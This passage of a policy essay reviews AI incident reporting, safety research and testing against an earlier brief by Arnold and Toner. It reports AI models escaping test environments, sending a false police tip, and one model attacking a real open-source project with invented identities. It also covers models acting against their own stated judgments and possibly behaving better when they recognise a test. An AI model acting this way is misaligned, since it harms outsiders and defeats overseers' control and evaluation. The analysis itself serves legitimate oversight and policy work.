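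The demand also showed how much companies and officials can disagree about openness. The task force wanted full public transparency. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents but leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned the number of visa applications from a State Department official who spoke to Axios.

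### Control incidents and control near misses

The day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more precise guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and sets out ten practices, from technical controls and drills to notifying the government and informing the public. It also recommends that companies give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

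The central term is a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight. The actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that had a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

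For Arnold and Toner, a near miss is an event that stops short of harm. The agencies use the term for an event that stops short of a loss of control, so an agent that crosses its limits and hurts nobody has already caused a control incident. Much of what counts as a near miss in the brief is therefore a full incident under the agencies' definitions, as long as an AI agent was acting outside its limits.

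The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits the definition. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too, because the model left a practice environment for a live government service. The false tip is a less clear case, because Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on real web pages. The model arguably did what its instructions allowed and broke only an implicit rule against sending the police false information. Arnold and Toner would probably have called this a specification failure.

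The guidance excludes actions directed by an attacker, for example through hidden instructions in what an agent reads. CSET's coders included attacks, as the painted school buses in the brief's drone scenario illustrate. The agencies want to separate models that go wrong by themselves from models that someone turns against their operators. That makes sense for research into control, but a company relying on this definition alone could leave out successful attacks, which matter just as much to the people harmed.

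Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. It also recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, and analyse root causes before restarting an agent. This is closer to what the brief recommended than anything in the state laws, because it covers near misses and includes finding out why they happened. But companies can ignore the guidance without penalty.

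### Bills and proposals to widen reporting

Two bills in the House of Representatives would go further. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a summary by House Science Committee Republicans, describes a plan for NIST, in consultation with CISA, to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The programme would include common definitions, technical standards and a national database. The committee approved the bill 35–0 in June 2026, before the summer's break-ins became a national issue. A second bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting mandatory.

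In November, Newsom's office also published recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the proposals followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

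*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposes that reporting regimes cover near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly. The liability problem that McGregor described hinders both aims, and Hoefer adds that regulators and prosecutors could use a candid report as readily as plaintiffs could. The task force instead warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. That warning may speed up reports of incidents that would become public anyway, but it gives companies little reason to voluntarily report others.

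In cybersecurity, even a popular reporting duty has been slow to take effect. The US government relied mainly on voluntary reports until Congress passed a mandatory reporting law in 2022, after major attacks such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. The law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) notes that CISA had already missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

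### How much of this came from the brief?

H.R. 9333 closely resembles Arnold and Toner's first recommendation. It has a central collection, common standards and voluntary participation, and NIST, which Arnold and Toner wanted to run a testbed, would be in charge. The resemblance does not show that the bill was based on the brief, because anyone who started from aviation or cybersecurity in 2026 could have arrived at the same design, as Arnold and Toner did in 2021.

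Official documents and their interpreters, where they give the origins of these rules, name sources other than the CSET brief. Singer and colleagues trace the approach of SB 53, in which companies disclose and the state verifies, to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The October guidance draws explicitly on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. NIST's wider work on AI incidents, including a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, responds to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes the plan's instruction to add AI to existing incident response doctrine. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists incident information sharing among areas for future work, five years after the brief called for it.

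The influence that can be documented is more modest. The brief got some attention on publication, including the *National Defense* article in which Toner discussed military systems. It also began a line of work at CSET that led to the centre's detailed designs for mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Research of this kind can reach lawmakers through the people who do it as well as through citations. For example, Kevin Wei, who with Lennart Heim compared reporting in nine industries, also co-wrote the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice.

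Toner kept making the case to much larger audiences. In a 2024 TED talk, *How to Govern AI — Even If It's Hard to Predict*, Toner called for incident reporting so that people could collect data on what went wrong and fix it, as they do after plane crashes and cyberattacks. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Toner emphasized transparency requirements, independent audits and whistleblower protection. By then Toner was well known for voting, as a member of OpenAI's board, to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, which probably won the idea more listeners than the brief had.

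The incidents seem to have mattered more than any paper. The White House made its demand on the day Anthropic briefed the task force, and cited Anthropic's disclosure as its reason. Still, H.R. 9333 cleared its committee in June, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in 2025, so the events of that summer and autumn cannot explain everything. Years of advocacy had made incident reporting a familiar proposal by the time officials wanted one, and the brief was an early part of that advocacy.

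## Safety research, testing, standards and work across borders

Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Arnold and Toner hoped their other three recommendations, on safety research, standards and testing, and cooperation with other countries, would prevent accidents. Safety research has grown quickly since 2021, and governments now test some of the most advanced models. But they need the companies' consent to run these tests, and during one test in 2026, an AI model targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test.

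### Safety research

Arnold and Toner thought that almost no AI research money went to safety. They wanted the federal government to fund research on robustness, specification and assurance, and work to make AI engineering a more rigorous discipline. The defence authorisation act for 2021 had already called on the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to invest in research on "trustworthy AI", but the amount of funding was still uncertain.

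*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified them based on their titles and abstracts. In 2021, 31 of 4,674 papers (0.7%) were about AI safety. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, 999 of 11,979 were (8.3%). The share rose most sharply in 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

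By this measure Arnold and Toner were right about 2021, but the count defines safety more narrowly than they did. It puts research on reliability, fairness and explaining models' decisions into separate categories. One of the brief's scenarios is a skin cancer app that misses tumours on dark skin because its developer trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. A paper on that problem would probably not be classed as safety research. The count also leaves out workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears.

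The largest topic over the whole period is interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, with 657 papers. Arnold and Toner had written that practical solutions for interpretability were far off. Only nine papers are about control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do.

None of this shows how much governments spent. A paper costs little compared with training a large model, so safety's share of spending could be far below its share of papers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced funding for 60 projects on AI alignment. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* puts the total at £27 million, including money from partners. Alignment research aims to make models reliably do what people intend, which covers much of what the brief called specification.

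Concern about underfunding persists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised to raise investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI's capabilities. It reports that revenues from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400% in a year.

### The testbed and the federal standards centre

In 2021 there was no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. Arnold and Toner proposed a National AI Testbed, a digital platform with standard datasets, code and test environments, which Congress would fund and NIST would build. IntelliMotor, the brief's fictional taxi company, could have run its new braking software on a shared collection of street scenes before sending it to every car. The test would have prevented the collisions only if the collection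 had included printed faces, which is one reason a testbed needs incident reports.

Parts of the idea exist. NIST has released Dioptra, free software for testing how well models withstand attacks. UK AISI has published its own testing framework, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme that began in 2024, gives researchers computing power, data and software to widen access to AI research. But each user has to fit Dioptra and Inspect to a particular system, and none of the three gives a maker of driverless taxis a standard test that its competitors also have to face.

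NIST did complete another task that Arnold and Toner mentioned. The 2021 defence act told it to write a framework for reducing AI risks, and it published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for risks and how the organisation will handle them.
- Map: work out where people will use the system, and whom it could affect.
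- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to act on, and do so.

The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can both follow it and release products of very different safety.

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023 to test advanced models. The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. No law established the centre, so an administration can reshape it.

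A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would change that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

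Agreed standards are still some way off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, UK AISI says it wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It also names as a partner a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably another name for CAISI.

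### How well testing works

Arnold and Toner did not expect testing to be enough, because nobody can test a modern model exhaustively. Companies can check a sample of its decisions, but a sample is a guide to average behaviour, not to extreme cases. If a model fails dangerously in one run out of 10,000, a test of 122 independent runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 failures.

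In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

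In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

In the brief's terms, this was a near miss. It was a specification failure, because the model pursued its goal by means nobody wanted, and an assurance failure, because the institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring of data leaving the institute's systems.

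The institute was unusually frank about the causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The mistaken instructions cannot fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the model behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

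Other evaluators had similar accidents. In the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four.

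UK AISI's disclosure was much closer to what Arnold and Toner had in mind than most company disclosures that year. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert and published its first report a week later, after telling GitHub, which hosts the software project. It then gave a few Anthropic researchers access to the full transcripts, and the two organisations published separate analyses on 23 October. It is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a third review. UK AISI has no AI product to sell, which probably made it easier to be open.

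### What the follow-up tests found

During the incident Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

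After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Even so, an evaluator who had only asked these models about right and wrong could have judged them much too favorably.

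The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so its good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Testing can still catch a failure early. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI ran a version of the exercise in which software simulated everything outside the model, so nothing could reach the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The institute had again switched off the safeguards, so the result shows what the model would attempt, not what the public version could do. The test found dangerous behaviour without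 hurting anyone, which is good evidence for Arnold and Toner's view that testing capacity is worth paying for.

Simulated tests can be unreliable, though, if the model recognizes them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiment because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results. Evaluators therefore have to choose between a realistic test that could do damage and a safe one that the model may recognize.

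Finding a failure also does not fix it, although developers seem able to make this one less common. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cites an assessment by Anthropic in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, which is still a high rate but far below the roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute new models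 to test.

The institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October analysis, so it had not lost access altogether. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. Voluntary testing has the same weakness as voluntary incident reporting, in that a company can withdraw when the results become awkward.

### Work across borders

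Arnold and Toner argued that American safety work would be far more effective if it drew on allies' researchers and market power. They named the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as possible forums.

Both have since begun work on AI incidents. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, meant to let countries record incidents in the same way. McGregor credits it with starting work on incident standards at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and other digital technology. The AI Incident Database and the OECD disagree on whether a driverless taxi's near miss is an incident or only a hazard, and such standards could settle the question.

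Agreement on a standard may be slow. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse argued in an article for the OECD that specialists in cybersecurity and in general safety have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one group's norms on the other delays adoption. The UK AISI incident shows why a standard has to serve both groups. GitHub and the maintainer needed to know that the model had attacked their software, and other evaluators needed to know why.

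Cooperation on testing has gone further. A network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had, but its joint work has continued.

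China is not a member, although Arnold and Toner had suggested engaging it on accident prevention. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly examined a Chinese model, Kimi K3, but they were assessing a competitor's product, not cooperating with China on accidents. They found that the model's cyber abilities trailed those of the leading American models.

In 2023 China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, either deliberate or unintentional. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

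This agreement addresses the kind of danger in the brief's missile scenario, but it would not have prevented that disaster. The American software fired only interceptors, and human commanders in China ordered the retaliatory strike because they believed they were under attack. They would have needed a trustworthy message from Washington within minutes saying that the launch was a mistake.
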